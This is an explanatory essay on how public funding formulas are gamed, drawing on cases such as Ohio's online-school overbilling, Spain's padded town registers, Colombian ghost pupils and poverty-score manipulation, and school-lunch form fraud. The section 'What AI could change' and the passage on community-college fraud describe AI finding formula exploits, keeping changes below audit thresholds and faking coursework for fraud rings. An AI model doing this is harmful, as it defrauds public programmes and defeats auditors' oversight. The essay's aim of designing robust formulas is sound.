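# Designing public funding formulas that stay robust when AI agents optimise against them

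## What is a public funding formula, and what counts as gaming it?

An allocation formula is a published rule that uses measured facts about a recipient, such as a school district, town, hospital or health insurer, to calculate how much public money it receives. Most of these facts are counts, such as the number of pupils enrolled, residents, children in poverty or patients with a given diagnosis. A count used to set the payment is called a count variable. Gaming a formula means raising one's payment without the change in need or service that the payment is meant to reflect. Although some gaming is illegal, much of it is legal.

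Formulas of this kind are old and common. The Morrill Act of 1862 gave every American state 30,000 acres of federal land for each of its senators and representatives, to be sold to found colleges. In fiscal year 2000, about 180 federal programmes distributed some $262 billion by formula, according to the National Research Council's *Statistical Issues in Allocating Funds by Formula* (2003), and states also used formulas to divide their own money among counties, cities and school districts.

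### Why governments pay by formula

The OECD's *Value for Money in School Education* describes roughly four ways a government can fund schools. Officials can judge each school's needs case by case, pay what the school cost last year with small adjustments, make schools bid or bargain, or apply one rule with fixed criteria to every school. Like a fixed rule, paying last year's costs is predictable, but it keeps funding the same staff even if the pupils have left.

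The case for a formula is largely that the alternatives look bad. The National Research Council points out that without one, legislators must either renegotiate the division of funds every budget period or leave it to administrators, who then face pressure from every recipient every year. A formula also lets districts forecast their income and lets outsiders check that similar districts got similar sums, which makes favouritism harder to hide.

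The council also describes a more cynical view, in which the formula is little more than cover for a political deal already made, and says reality lies somewhere in between. If a formula only reflects such a deal, nobody can say what need the payment was meant to follow, so nobody can say when a recipient has gamed it.

The qualities that make a formula fair also make it easier to game. An official with discretion can refuse to pay for a suspicious jump in enrolment, but a formula includes no such check unless someone writes it in. Anyone can read the formula and work out which number is worth raising, and the recipient often supplies that number. Foremny, Jofre-Monseny and Solé-Ollé (2017) observe in *‘Ghost citizens’*, a study of Spanish municipal grants, that most formula grants can be manipulated because recipients know things that the paying government does not. They see a trade-off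 even in a plain count of residents. A national census every ten years is hard for a town to manipulate but expensive and soon out of date, while the town's own register is current but under the town's control.

### One district's payment

Tennessee's school formula, the Tennessee Investment in Student Achievement (TISA), is a convenient example because the state publishes all its numbers. The base amount for 2026–27 is $7,530 per pupil (Sycamore Institute, *Fiscal Capacity 101*, 2026). *TISA Overview* (Durski and Burkholder, 2026), a briefing by two officials of the state's education department, lists the weights added to the base. A pupil from a poor family adds 25% of the base. A pupil with a disability or another "unique learning need" adds between 15% and 150%, depending on which of ten levels applies.

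The real formula has more parts, among them extra money for sparsely populated districts, early literacy and vocational courses. Leave those out, put every pupil with a disability at the third level (40%), and the payment is

payment = B × (N + 0.25 × P + 0.40 × D)

where B is the base amount, N the number of pupils, P the number with a poverty label and D the number with a disability label. Take an invented district with 2,000 pupils, of whom 600 are poor and 300 have a disability:

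| Part of the formula | Count | Dollars per head | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 2,000 | $7,530.00 | $15,060,000 |
| Poverty weight | 600 | $1,882.50 | $1,129,500 |
| Disability weight | 300 | $3,012.00 | $903,600 |
| Payment | | | $17,093,100 |

The third column shows how much funding one more of each adds. A new pupil with no label adds $7,530, a poverty label on a pupil already enrolled adds $1,882.50, and a disability label adds $3,012. A pupil can receive both weights, because no weight excludes another under the Tennessee statute as published by Counsel Stack, so a new pupil with both labels adds $12,424.50.

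When all ten levels are included, a child's level affects funding more than the label does. The lowest level is worth $1,129.50 and the highest $11,295, so moving one child from the lowest to the highest adds $10,165.50, more than the base amount for enrolling a new child.

These sums are revenue, not profit. To receive the disability money, a Tennessee district must have an assessment of the child and a plan for providing services, which cost money to deliver. A district that labels a child and then delivers everything in the plan may well lose money. The temptation to label is greatest where the services cost little or nobody checks that they are delivered.

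But the district's own taxpayers bear almost none of the cost of a label. The state pays 70% of the base and weights, and the counties together pay the other 30%, split according to an index of how much each can raise. Durski and Burkholder's sample county carries 0.75% of the local share. If a district there adds one poverty label, the county pays about $4 more, and taxpayers elsewhere in Tennessee cover the other $1,878.

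Funding also depends on when and how often the state counts pupils. Tennessee averages membership over nine reporting periods a year, so a pupil who appears in only one of them adds roughly a ninth of the base, or $837. Under the formula that TISA replaced, the state counted poor pupils once, on 1 October, so a pupil labelled as poor on that day brought in the full amount.

The weights add $1.95 billion in 2025–26 to about $7 billion in base funding, according to *TISA Weighted Funding*, a summary from the state Comptroller's office (Pams and Francis, 2025).

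### Weights, headcounts and notches

Weighted funding, which Tennessee uses, pays extra for each person placed in a category. The main alternative for disability money is census-based funding, also called capitation, which pays on total enrolment regardless of how many pupils are labelled as disabled. Kolbe's *Understanding State Funding Models for Special Education* describes two versions. A state can pay a flat amount for every pupil, disabled or not, or it can assume that a fixed percentage of pupils need special education and pay on that. Alabama assumes 5% and then applies a multiplier of 2.5. A school there gains nothing from labelling another pupil, so the formula is census-based even though the multiplier makes it look like weighted funding.

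Suppose the invented district's state switched to this method and assumed that 15% of pupils have a disability. The district would still receive $17,093,100, since 15% of its 2,000 pupils is 300. Labelling another pupil as disabled would add nothing. Enrolling another pupil would add $7,981.80, up from $7,530, so part of the reward for labelling would become a reward for enrolment. A district of the same size with 400 disabled pupils would get the same money as one with 300, although weighted funding would have paid it $301,200 more.

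Congress made this trade in 1997, when it began basing growth in states' federal special-education grants on population figures instead of the number of pupils identified. Some states mix the methods and pay districts for each identified pupil up to a ceiling, which in Oregon is 11% of enrolment. Districts receive no money for additional pupils identified above the ceiling but must still serve them.

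A notch is a threshold above which a higher rate applies to everyone counted. Under income tax, by contrast, a higher rate normally applies only to the income above the threshold. The Spanish grant that Foremny and colleagues study has notches at 5,000, 20,000 and 50,000 residents, where the weight on every resident rises from 1 to 1.17, then 1.3, then 1.4. In 2005, a town of up to 5,000 people received €96 a head, and a town just above that size received €113. The 5,001st resident therefore raised a town's grant from €480,000 to about €565,000, while each resident before that added €96.

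Tennessee's formula also has notches. It adds 5% of the base, or $376.50, for every pupil in a district of 1,000 or fewer. Ignoring other weights, a district that enrols its 1,001st pupil gains $7,530 but loses $376,500, so it has a reason to keep its count down. The state's safety net would not apply, because it is for districts whose funding falls by more than 5% in a year, and this fall is 4.7%. The formula also adds 5% of the base for every pupil in a school where at least 40% are poor. If the same labels set the school's poverty rate, the 200th label in a school of 500 is worth $190,132.50, compared with $1,882.50 for the 199th.

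### Misreporting, relabelling and real response

Recipients can raise a count in ways that differ a great deal, legally and morally. Three cases from the invented district show the range.

Misreporting is gaming a formula by giving false information. For example, if thirty children move away over the summer and the district keeps them on its rolls all year, it collects $225,900 for pupils it does not teach.

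Suppose a nine-year-old reads slowly. Last year her class teacher gave her extra help, and nobody filled in a form. This year the school refers her for assessment, the assessor finds a learning disability, and the district receives $3,012. Her difficulty is real, but her funding category has changed. If the school referred her for the money, and her needs and teaching stay the same, this is relabelling, a form of gaming that uses discretion in the rules to move real people into a better-paid category.

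The district starts a bus service across its boundary, and fifty pupils from the neighbouring district enrol. This is a real response, meaning an actual change in behaviour made to earn the payment. It is not gaming, because the district now has to teach those pupils, so the service has moved along with the money. It can still be a poor use of public funds, because the state as a whole has the same number of pupils as before and the added cost of the bus service.

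Only misreporting is plainly fraud. An auditor can visit the school and establish that the thirty children are not there. Relabelling rarely leaves a false statement to find, because two competent assessors may disagree about the same slow reader. Kolbe notes that states rely heavily on local educators' professional judgement in these decisions. Relabelling becomes misreporting when an assessor records symptoms that nobody observed, but proving this would take a second assessment, and even that might not be enough.

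A rise in a count proves little by itself, because motive is hard to see from outside. The nine-year-old may have needed the label all along. Kolbe describes the opposite pressure, where educators short of money may hold down the number of children they find eligible because federal law obliges them to serve every child they identify. If the count goes up when money arrives, the district may be gaming the formula or catching up on children it had passed over. To tell which, an investigator needs other evidence, such as an independent assessment of the children or evidence of what services they went on to receive.

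Counts also change for reasons unrelated to schools. Tennessee's poverty label depends mainly on whether a family receives food or cash assistance. *Economically Disadvantaged Funding* (Burkholder, 2026) shows that the average number of labelled pupils fell by about 8% between fiscal 2024 and fiscal 2026, although the definition did not change. Adding children who qualify through Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, would bring in about 120,000 more pupils and cost $233 million a year. The count would then rise steeply without any gaming or increase in poverty.

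### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Goodhart's law often comes up in discussions of measures tied to money. Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, wrote in a 1975 conference paper on the money supply, later reprinted as *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984), that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control. In *Whither Now?* (1997), Goodhart called the law a "jocular footnote" and explained what had prompted it. In the early 1970s, statistical relationships between money and the economy were failing in most developed countries, and the one that failed worst was nearly always the one the central bank had picked as its indicator. The better-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's paper on university audits,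 *‘Improving ratings’* (1997).

Campbell's law, named after the American psychologist Donald Campbell, fits school funding more closely. Campbell wrote that the more a society uses a quantitative indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will distort the process it is supposed to monitor. In one of his examples, an experiment in Texarkana paid private contractors according to pupils' gains on a test, and the contractors taught the answers to specific test questions. For a funding formula, the distortion is more worrying than the corruption, because an inflated disability count not only wastes money but may also keep a child in the wrong classroom for years.

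Both laws describe tendencies, without specifying how large the effect is or how quickly it appears. Campbell thought some indicators, including the census, resisted corruption fairly well, and he wanted researchers to find out why.

### What AI could change

An exploit is a specific course of action that gains money from a gap between a rule's wording and its purpose. Someone has to find it, carry it out and, if it would not survive scrutiny, conceal it. AI could make all three steps easier, though probably not equally. Finding the 1,001st-pupil problem takes arithmetic and a patient reading of public documents, for which a small district might once have needed a consultant. AI models have already found gaps in simulated rules. AI makes an exploit easier to carry out when the work is paperwork, such as drafting referrals or sorting pupil records by which relabelling would bring in the most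 money, but it helps much less when the work is running buses or building houses. Concealment could also become easier if a model can keep each change small enough to escape an audit or write supporting files that look genuine.

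## How have schools and towns inflated the number of people they are paid for?

Schools and towns can inflate a headcount because the government that pays them seldom counts the people itself. It usually relies on a list that the school or town keeps, and a name can stay on the list long after the person has left. The size of the error depends largely on who keeps the list and whether anyone else checks it.

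### Ohio's online schools

The Electronic Classroom of Tomorrow (ECOT) was an online school in Ohio that opened in 2000 and became the state's largest charter school. As a charter school, it ran on state money but had no locally elected board. Its pupils worked on software from home. Ohio paid ECOT for 15,322 full-time pupils in 2015–16, but state officials could later document only 41% of them, according to Herold and Harwin's *Student Login Records at Ohio E-Schools Spark $80 Million Dispute* (2017).

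The state paid online schools a base of $5,900 per pupil and expected them to offer each pupil 920 hours of learning a year. For a long time it relied on written certification from the schools that the pupils had enrolled and that the school had offered the hours. An online school also has no classroom where a visitor could notice that pupils were absent. In 2003 the Associated Press reported that ECOT had billed the state for ineligible pupils, including nine children under five. In other years, according to press accounts, the school reported too few pupils and lost money it was due, so some of the errors probably came from poor record-keeping.

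In 2014 Ohio's education department began asking online schools for records of when pupils logged in and out. It first checked Provost Academy Ohio, a small school that had reported the equivalent of 162 full-time pupils for 2014–15. The records supported about 32. Provost agreed to repay nearly $800,000 of the $1 million it had received. The department then audited 13 more online schools and concluded that nine of them had over-reported by more than 12,000 pupils in total, including more than 9,000 at ECOT.

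ECOT refused to hand over its records until a judge ordered it to in August 2016, and then sued to have the audit thrown out. It argued mainly that the law told schools to "offer" 920 hours and did not say that pupils had to use them. On that reading, a child who enrolled and never logged in would earn the school a full year's payment. The school also complained that the state had changed its method without warning, that log-ins don't capture time a child spends reading a book or on a field trip, and that nobody asks ordinary schools with high truancy to prove that their pupils are engaged.

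The complaint about ordinary schools is partly fair, since they also get paid for pupils who sit in class and learn nothing. But Herold and Harwin calculated that officials could document only 227 hours on the school's software for the average ECOT pupil, about a quarter of the 920, and books and field trips could hardly account for the rest. According to Education Week, investigators counted only 6,313 full-time pupils even after crediting offline work that the school could document. The records point more to children who enrolled and then did very little than to invented names. That makes ECOT harder to classify than a school that keeps departed children on its rolls, because whether it exploited the rules or misreported its numbers depends on whether the law paid for offering schooling or for schooling that took place.

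The courts sided with the state. A county judge, Jenifer French, ruled against ECOT in December 2016, and in August 2018 the Ohio Supreme Court ruled 4–2 that the department could use data on pupils' participation to set the payment. By then the state board of education had ordered the school to repay $60 million, as Herold reported in *Ohio Orders Cyber Charter to Return $60 Million* (2017). The exact sum, $60.4 million, was about $6,700 for each pupil the state could not verify. In July 2017 the Supreme Court refused to block collection, and the state could start deducting $2.5 million a month from the school's aid. Repayment would have taken two years at that rate, but the school closed in 2018.

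In 2021 the Ohio Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that ECOT could not appeal the repayment order in the lower courts. Court News Ohio's *Closed Online School Cannot Challenge Order to Repay State $60 Million* shows that the justices disagreed about whether the word "final" in the statute ruled out an appeal. They did not revisit how the state had counted the pupils.

The department maintained that it had always had the authority to ask for log-in records but had chosen not to use it. The schools' software already held the evidence. The state let the overpayments build up until they were too large for the school to pay back. A check in any earlier year would have done less harm to everyone, including the pupils.

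### Spain's ghost citizens

Spain had earlier made the opposite change to Ohio, which moved from trusting schools to checking them. Until 1998, Spain divided its main grant to towns using census figures, which the national statistical office collected by visiting every household. Towns complained that these figures were out of date. The government had confidence in the office's new computerised checks, so that year it switched to the population registers that towns maintain themselves.

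The checks worked well for people who moved within Spain, because registering in a new town revealed the move, but badly for immigrants who went home, since few people tell the town hall that they are leaving the country. Towns were supposed to find out who had gone, but had little reason to look. They also registered owners of second homes without asking how much of the year those people spent there. Some people appeared twice under slightly different names. The statistical office could lower a town's figure but could not fine it. Unless a court found forgery, the main financial consequence for a town that got caught was that its grant returned to the correct amount.

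Crossing 5,000 residents raised the rate a town received for every resident, so a few extra people could bring in a lot of money. In 2005 the rate was €96 per resident below the threshold and €113 above it. A town with 4,990 residents received €479,040, and with 5,001 it would have received €565,113. The eleven extra people would have brought in €86,073, or about €7,825 each.

If towns near the threshold padded their registers, too few would report just under 5,000 residents and too many just over. Economists call this pile-up bunching. Foremny and colleagues pooled the registers for 1998–2011 and compared the number of towns at each size with a smooth curve fitted to sizes away from the threshold. Counting each town once a year, they found 362 more than expected between 5,000 and 5,800 residents, and the same number missing between 3,850 and 5,000. About a tenth of the towns that belonged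 in the lower range had moved above the threshold. The towns that padded most seem to have added around 1,150 people to a true population of 3,850. The average addition across all towns in the lower range was 62.

A town could also have crossed the line honestly, by attracting people. Three findings count against that explanation:

- The 2001 and 2011 censuses, which the towns did not control, show no pile-up at 5,000.
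- The stock of housing grew no faster in towns close to the threshold than elsewhere.
- The pile-up shrank once the statistical office tightened its checks.

Foremny and colleagues also looked at towns that had more than 5,000 residents on the register but fewer in the 2001 census. These towns tended to have many foreign residents and second homes, which were the hardest to check, and low election turnout. The researchers suggest that voters there were less likely to punish a mayor for cheating.

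After the 2001 census, towns had until the end of 2004 to justify any large difference between the census and their register or correct the register. From 2005, immigrants from outside the European Union had to renew their registration every two years, and the first deletions were due that December. The excess above the threshold fell from 155 town-years between 1998 and 2005 to 35 between 2006 and 2011, or from about 19 towns a year to about six. (The two totals do not add up to 362 because the economists redrew the range for each period.) The economists describe the over-reporting as almost gone, which is a little generous, but a drop of 70% is large for what was mostly a change in paperwork. Because the reforms overlapped, the comparison cannot show how much each one contributed.

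How much the cheating cost the grant system is much less certain than whether it happened. Foremny and colleagues estimate that doubling the grant per head would raise the average town's reported population by 1.3%. Applying that ratio to all €2.85 billion of transfers in 2001 gives about €37 million, which they round to €40 million a year. The calculation assumes that towns far from a threshold respond to money the same way as towns next to one. When they used the census instead of the fitted curve, the ratio fell to 1.0%, which would put the total nearer €29 million. Even the lower figure exceeds the yearly cost of a full census, which is about €16 million if the €162 million spent on the 2001 count is spread over the ten years between censuses.

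National tax revenue fixed the total amount available, so a town that inflated its population took money from other towns. In 2009 the statistical office published an audit of Santa Cruz de Tenerife, a city in the Canary Islands, that identified nearly 15,000 ghost citizens, around 7% of the population. About 2,500 were foreigners who had left, and most of the rest were Spanish nationals without valid identity documents or proof that they had registered. The city had received an estimated €40 million too much over ten years. The mayor of nearby Las Palmas put his own city's loss at €6.5 million and asked for compensation.

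Santa Cruz also shows a limit of the statistical method. With more than 200,000 people, the city was far from any notch, so its ghost residents would never have appeared as bunching. A smooth distribution at 5,000 means that towns have stopped padding their registers to cross that threshold, but they may still be padding them to collect €96 for each extra resident.

Some efforts to raise the count are hard to call fraud. In 2014 the town of Cardona, near Barcelona, was in danger of falling below 5,000 registered residents. Its mayor wrote to residents asking them to help enlarge the register, and enclosed instructions. The law requires people to register where they spend most of the year, so a weekend visitor who responded by registering in Cardona would have been registering in the wrong place, but the town would not have forged any records.

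### When the town does not control the count

Belgian towns keep registers too, but the interior ministry verifies what they send and compares it with large population surveys, so a mayor there would find it much harder to invent residents. De Witte, Geys and Lauritz Schönhage (2018), in *Strategic public policy around population thresholds*, studied all 589 Belgian municipalities between 1977 and 2016 and found that mayors near a threshold tried to attract real residents.

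The Belgian population thresholds that De Witte and colleagues examined raise the pay of the mayor and the mayor's deputies and add seats to the council, although Foremny and colleagues describe the reward as a grant similar to Spain's. Towns just below a threshold approved six to nine more building permits for apartments in a year than they otherwise would have, an increase of 15% to 23%. They did not approve significantly more permits for single-family houses, which take longer to build and hold fewer people per plot. Their local taxes also rose more slowly than elsewhere. After 2001, when the law began to set mayors' pay by the population on 1 January of an election year, the extra permits came about three years before the vote, early enough for people to move in.

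De Witte and colleagues found no significant bunching of towns just above the population threshold. A town can control its building permits but not how many families arrive, so it cannot aim for a population of exactly 5,001. The evidence on permits is also fairly weak, since the estimates are statistically significant only at the loosest conventional level and only for some definitions of "near" the threshold. It is more persuasive that permits rose only where the sitting mayor later returned to office and collected the higher salary.

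Building homes brings in real residents, which a state might welcome, but it can still be a bad deal for the town. For six municipalities with just under 20,000 residents, De Witte and colleagues calculated that passing 20,000 would add €65,211 a year to the pay of the mayor and deputies. The lower taxes that helped to attract newcomers cost each town about €115,682, or €1.77 for every euro of extra pay.

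Foremny and colleagues think strict monitoring explains the contrast, because towns that cannot falsify the register have to change the population itself. This fits the timing in Spain, but a comparison of two countries is weak evidence, and people may respond differently to a mayor's salary than to a town's budget.

Evidence from France suggests that outside control of the count does not fully prevent inflated numbers. The national statistics office runs a rolling census that surveys each town below 10,000 people in full every five years and samples larger ones annually. Yet Jaaidane and Larribeau (2025), in *When the Money Stops*, found that towns bunch around the population thresholds for an urban grant, using data for 2014–2024. Substantial money is at stake, as only 10% of towns with between 5,000 and 10,000 people qualify for the grant, compared with two-thirds of those above 10,000.

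French towns hire the census workers, check the address lists and encourage people to take part. A town hall that wants to reach 10,000 residents can therefore try harder to find missing households than one well above that threshold. Counting actual residents is not misreporting, but if only towns near a threshold make the effort, the formula will overpay them relative to the rest. Council seats, mayors' allowances and the handling of property-sale taxes also change at these thresholds, and some towns appear to prefer staying below them. This makes it difficult to say how much of the bunching the grant causes.

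In Brazil, the manipulation happened above the municipal level. The federal government shares tax revenue with municipalities through a fund that sorts them into 18 population brackets. In 1991, a municipality with up to 10,188 inhabitants had a funding coefficient of 0.6, and one more inhabitant raised it by a third, to 0.8. Between censuses, the formula used official population estimates. In *Are Rules-based Government Programs Shielded from Special-Interest Politics?*, Litschig (2012) found that the distribution of the 1991 estimates jumped at the bracket boundaries, while the distributions of the 1991 census counts and earlier years' estimates were smooth there.

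The error lasted because the government then froze the 1991 allocations. Municipalities that the estimates had placed above a boundary received about $3.6 million more on average over the 1990s than they otherwise would have. For small municipalities, the extra money came to around 15% of the annual budget.

Litschig inferred the motive from voting records. Places where right-wing and other parties had roughly equal support were 16 percentage points more likely to get a favourable estimate than opposition strongholds, and 8 points more likely than strongholds of the right, which held the presidency. The effect came entirely from places whose governor or mayor did not belong to the right. The government seems to have been courting voters it might win over, although Foremny and colleagues summarise the study as showing that the president's allies gained most. Spain's remedy, stricter checks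 of towns' figures by a central agency, would not have helped here because the fault lay in the central figures.

### Ghost pupils in Colombia and Kenya

Most studies of inflated counts have to infer the inflation from statistical patterns, but in Colombia auditors went to look for the pupils that schools had reported. The education ministry pays for most schooling there, and about 90% of its money covers teachers' salaries, which depend on how many pupils a school reports. After allegations that officials were inventing pupils, the ministry hired private firms in 2012 to check every enrolled child in the country.

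*Political Incentives and Corruption*, by Fergusson, Harker and colleagues, describes how the audit worked. The audit firms took the enrolment lists as they stood on 30 June and announced their visits only afterwards, so no school could change its list in advance. The ministry avoided hiring local auditors and paid a separate set of firms to check the auditors' work. Auditors visited each school and verified pupils face to face. When a child was absent, they asked for evidence such as grade records or exam papers the child had written. Schools and local education offices had two days to dispute a finding, which left little time to forge evidence.

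The auditors reached 8.17 million of the 8.68 million pupils on the lists and found 148,410 ghost pupils, or 1.8%. Fergusson and colleagues put the direct cost at about $110 million, or 3.5% of the salary transfers. The share varied by place. In the port of Buenaventura, where the mayor had formed a group of head teachers and politicians to divert education money, ghosts made up 4.24% of the roll.

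The researchers then tested whether political connections made the problem worse. Towns where the mayor and the regional governor belong to the same party may differ from other towns in many ways, so the researchers focused on close elections, in which a few votes decided whether the parties matched. A match raised the share of ghost pupils by about 0.3 standard deviations. Neither true enrolment nor test scores improved, which counts against the theory that mayors invented pupils to give real ones a better education. Discretionary hiring and complaints about officials both rose. The revised version, *Birds of a Feather Collude Together* (2023), adds that the mayor's relatives became more likely to get jobs under the governor, and the governor's relatives more likely to get jobs in the town.

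Local control made the inflation of enrolment figures worse in Colombia, as it had in Spain. The effect of a political match was stronger in municipalities that ran their own education departments. Those departments hired the teachers, supervised the head teachers and helped to compile the enrolment figures, so outsiders had fewer chances to notice a problem. When the Buenaventura scandal broke, the regional education secretary said her office could offer technical advice but could not intervene.

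Until 2003, Kenya's public primary schools relied on fees from parents, so they gained no money by inventing pupils. That year the government abolished fees and began paying schools a grant per pupil. Enrolment in the education ministry's records jumped, but household surveys, which ask families whether their children attend school, showed no increase, according to the Center for Global Development, a research institute in Washington.

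Sandefur and Glassman (2014), in *The Political Economy of Bad Data*, found the same divergence when Rwanda made a similar change. Their summary, *Why African Stats Are Often Wrong*, reports that across their sample of African countries, official enrolment exceeded the survey figure by 2.4 percentage points before school fees were abolished, and that the gap then grew by about 10 points. They conclude that schools were misleading their own governments, which then planned for pupils who were not there.

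This evidence is less direct than Colombia's, because nobody visited the schools to check which names were false. Official records and surveys can disagree for innocent reasons, such as recording children's ages differently, but those differences would normally have existed under the fee system too, so they would not explain why the gap widened once funding depended on enrolment. Some officials may also have wanted the new policy to look successful, and national totals don't show whether counts were inflated for that reason or because head teachers wanted larger grants.

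### AI-assisted fake students at American colleges

Fake enrolment at American community colleges differs from all these cases because criminal rings run the scheme and get the money. These colleges offer cheap two-year courses and admit almost anyone. The rings apply under stolen identities, enrol in online classes and collect the grants and loans meant for students. Because tuition is low, much of the aid goes to the supposed student as cash for living costs.

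The Associated Press reported in June 2025 that California's colleges had recorded 1.2 million fraudulent applications in 2024, which led to 223,000 suspected fake enrolments. Thieves took at least $11.1 million in aid that the colleges could not recover. That is about $50 for each suspected fake enrolment, so most evidently brought in no aid. This can still be worthwhile for a fraud ring if each attempt costs very little. Chatbots help by joining online classes and submitting enough work to make the student look real until the aid arrives.

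Colleges have responded with software that screens applications, and some teachers have removed most of a class. In June 2025 the federal education department told colleges to check government-issued identification for certain first-time aid applicants that summer, about 125,000 people, while it prepared broader screening for the autumn. Identity checks directly target the use of stolen names, but they burden applicants who lack documents or cannot easily come to campus.

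Colleges have mixed incentives to remove fake students. A fake student takes a place that a real one needed, and the college may have to absorb the lost aid. But where a state pays colleges by enrolment, a fake student still enrolled on count day also brings in money, so a college that removes fake students promptly can receive less than one that doesn't look for them.

For school funding, the faked coursework matters more than the stolen identities. Ohio caught ECOT because the software had no record of activity by thousands of absent children, and faking such records in 2016 would have taken a great deal of labour. A chatbot that can attend class for a fraud ring could also attend for a school's missing pupils.

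## How have poverty counts been manipulated?

Auditors can check a school's enrolment by visiting and counting the children, but they can't see how much the parents earn. A formula that allocates money by poverty therefore needs an indirect measure. Governments mostly use forms that families fill in, scores calculated from household surveys, or matches to benefit and tax records.

American schools have long relied on forms in which parents state their family's size and income. School or district staff use these forms to decide which children qualify for free or reduced-price lunches. The number who qualify then serves as a poverty count for other funding, so a school may receive more money if staff approve more children.

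Many poorer countries use surveys to measure poverty because most of their people work informally and have no income records. In these surveys, called proxy-means tests, interviewers ask about the house, possessions and family members, and a formula turns the answers into an estimate of how poor the household is. A central agency usually sets the formula, but the household, the interviewer and the person who types in the answers can each change the result.

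With matching, a child counts as poor if the family already receives a benefit such as food assistance, or if tax records show a low income. Tennessee's poverty label works mainly this way. Schools cannot alter the count directly, but it includes the benefit agency's mistakes and misses poor families that never claimed benefits.

### Colombia's poverty score

In the early 1990s Colombia created a proxy-means test called SISBEN, from the Spanish for System of Beneficiary Selection. It scored families from 0 (poorest) to 100, and urban families scoring 47 or less qualified for subsidised health insurance. The score decided which families got benefits, not how much money a town received, so SISBEN was not strictly an allocation formula. But municipalities ran the interviews and processed the answers, and mayors could win votes by getting people into the programme.

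*Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2010) examines records of about 18 million urban residents from 1994 to 2003. In the early years, many people thought an interview was enough to make them eligible, and municipalities held unusually large numbers of interviews around mayoral elections, especially in 1997. Mayors who timed interviews this way were trying to win votes but were not necessarily breaking a rule.

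Some time after July 1997, the national planning agency gave municipal administrators a presentation, also issued as a pamphlet, on how to calculate the score. From 1998, many more families scored just below the cut-off of 47 than just above it, and the gap widened until 2003. The pamphlet reduced the effort needed to discover an exploit, as distinct from the effort needed to carry it out, because officials no longer had to guess which answers would bring a family under the cut-off. Publication may not explain the whole change. The public was also learning that benefits depended on a low score, so demand for low scores would probably have risen anyway.

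Any cheating usually seems to have happened in the recorded answers rather than by overwriting the final score. When Camacho and Conover recalculated the scores from those answers, most matched. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people on a single day and gave all of them a score of 31. They lived in different neighbourhoods, but their records showed identical schooling, earnings and possessions, and named the same supervisor, coordinator and data-entry worker. Across the country, the economists flagged about 415,000 people with suspiciously similar answers. Of these, 97% scored below the cut-off, compared with about half the people in a 1993 survey that had no benefits attached.

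A recession in 1999 would not have produced a sharp drop exactly at the cut-off of 47. It would have shifted scores generally, which might have pushed more families under 47 without any manipulation. National household surveys in 1997 and 2003, which did not decide anyone's benefits, showed no such drop. Camacho and Conover also did not find that municipalities had moved on to poorer neighbourhoods.

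The manipulation also varied with local politics. In the six months before a mayoral election, the drop at 47 was larger in municipalities where the previous election had been close. In the other periods tested, closeness made no difference. Mayors could not serve consecutive terms, but they could help their party or run for another office. Municipalities with more community organisations or higher newspaper circulation had slightly smaller drops, but this evidence is weaker because such places may differ from others in many ways.

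By a rough calculation, cheating lowered the scores of about three million people between 1994 and 2003. That was a third of the number who should have qualified according to survey data, and it cost about 7% of the health and social security budget. Some of them may really have been poor, in which case the cheating corrected a mistake in the formula. But an equally poor family with a more honest mayor would have been left out of the programme.

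To catch this cheating, an auditor would have had to compare each family's circumstances with its recorded answers. Because the people were real, a headcount like the one that later uncovered Colombia's ghost pupils would not have caught it.

In 2003 the government began a second survey with a new questionnaire and kept the scoring formula secret. It also restricted interviews and the award of benefits before elections in certain municipalities. These changes made bulk manipulation harder, but Camacho and Conover cite later research that found individuals manipulating the second survey too.

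### False statements on school-lunch forms

A parent who understates the family's income on a school lunch form saves the price of the meals, and this can also bring the school more money. A school that didn't know about the false statement has not gamed the formula, but the state still overpays, and the school has little reason to investigate.

New Jersey bases part of its aid to school districts on the number of pupils who qualify for free or reduced-price lunches. In 2011–12 a family of four qualified for free meals with an income of up to $29,055, and for reduced-price meals with up to $41,348. The New Jersey Office of the State Comptroller's *Fraudulent School Lunch Program Applications Filed by Public Employees* (2013) reviewed 15 districts. Federal rules generally required districts to check 3% of approved applications a year, choosing those with incomes closest to the limit, and forbade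 them to check more without a specific reason. In 2010–11 the checks reduced or ended benefits in 63% of cases, ranging from 39% in Millville to 95% in Trenton.

The 63% may include families who did not lie. The comptroller also found that 56% of the applicants chosen for checking lost their benefits because they sent no documents. If both figures cover the same applicants, only about 7% sent documents that led to a cut, or roughly one in six of those who replied. Some of those who did not reply had presumably lied, but others may have found the paperwork too much trouble. Forms close to the limit are also unusual, because a small mistake there can change the result, so the 63% cannot be applied to the forms that nobody checked.

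Parents could also exploit the way forms were chosen for checking. Anyone could find the federal manual online and learn which incomes would lead to a check, and a parent could avoid one by claiming to be much poorer. If a district did ask for proof, a parent who had lied could ignore the request and usually lose only the lunches.

The evidence against public employees is stronger, because investigators could compare their forms with other information about their pay. The comptroller identified 101 households in which a public employee, or the employee's spouse or partner, appeared to have given false information. Together with eight similar cases, these households understated their income by $13.9 million over three years, an average of about $42,500 a year each. Some applicants left out a spouse's income altogether, and one school board member told investigators that her income was "none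 of their damn business". Several people said they had reported take-home pay instead of gross pay, which is an easy mistake but hardly explains gaps of this size.

Chicago's schools have served free meals to every pupil since 2014–15, but the district kept an income form and used it to help divide money among schools. Parents still had a reason to understate their income, because many schools waived fees for children who qualified, including college application fees of typically around $75 each. An administrator at one high school told investigators that parents "just submit it over and over until they get it right".

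The Chicago Board of Education Office of the Inspector General's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report* (2025) compared employees' forms with their district salaries. Of 880 employees whose children qualified through a form in 2023–24, 619 had at least one child who appeared not to qualify, and 134 of those employees earned $100,000 or more. Some of the children may have qualified as foster children or because they lived with another parent. But the comparison left out spouses' incomes, which would have put more families over the limit. The 70% rate is probably too high for parents in general, since school employees have regular salaries and many other applicants do not.

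Both investigations used information that public bodies already had. In February 2012 the federal agriculture department told states that districts could use their own payrolls to identify doubtful forms from employees, but New Jersey's agriculture department forgot to pass this on.

### Inflation by schools

During 2018–19 and 2019–20, a Chicago elementary school marked at least 88 pupils as eligible although the incomes their parents had reported on the forms were above the limit. One family of four had reported $330,000 a year. The inspector general held one clerk mainly responsible and estimated that the school received between $81,054 and $135,090 too much over the two years.

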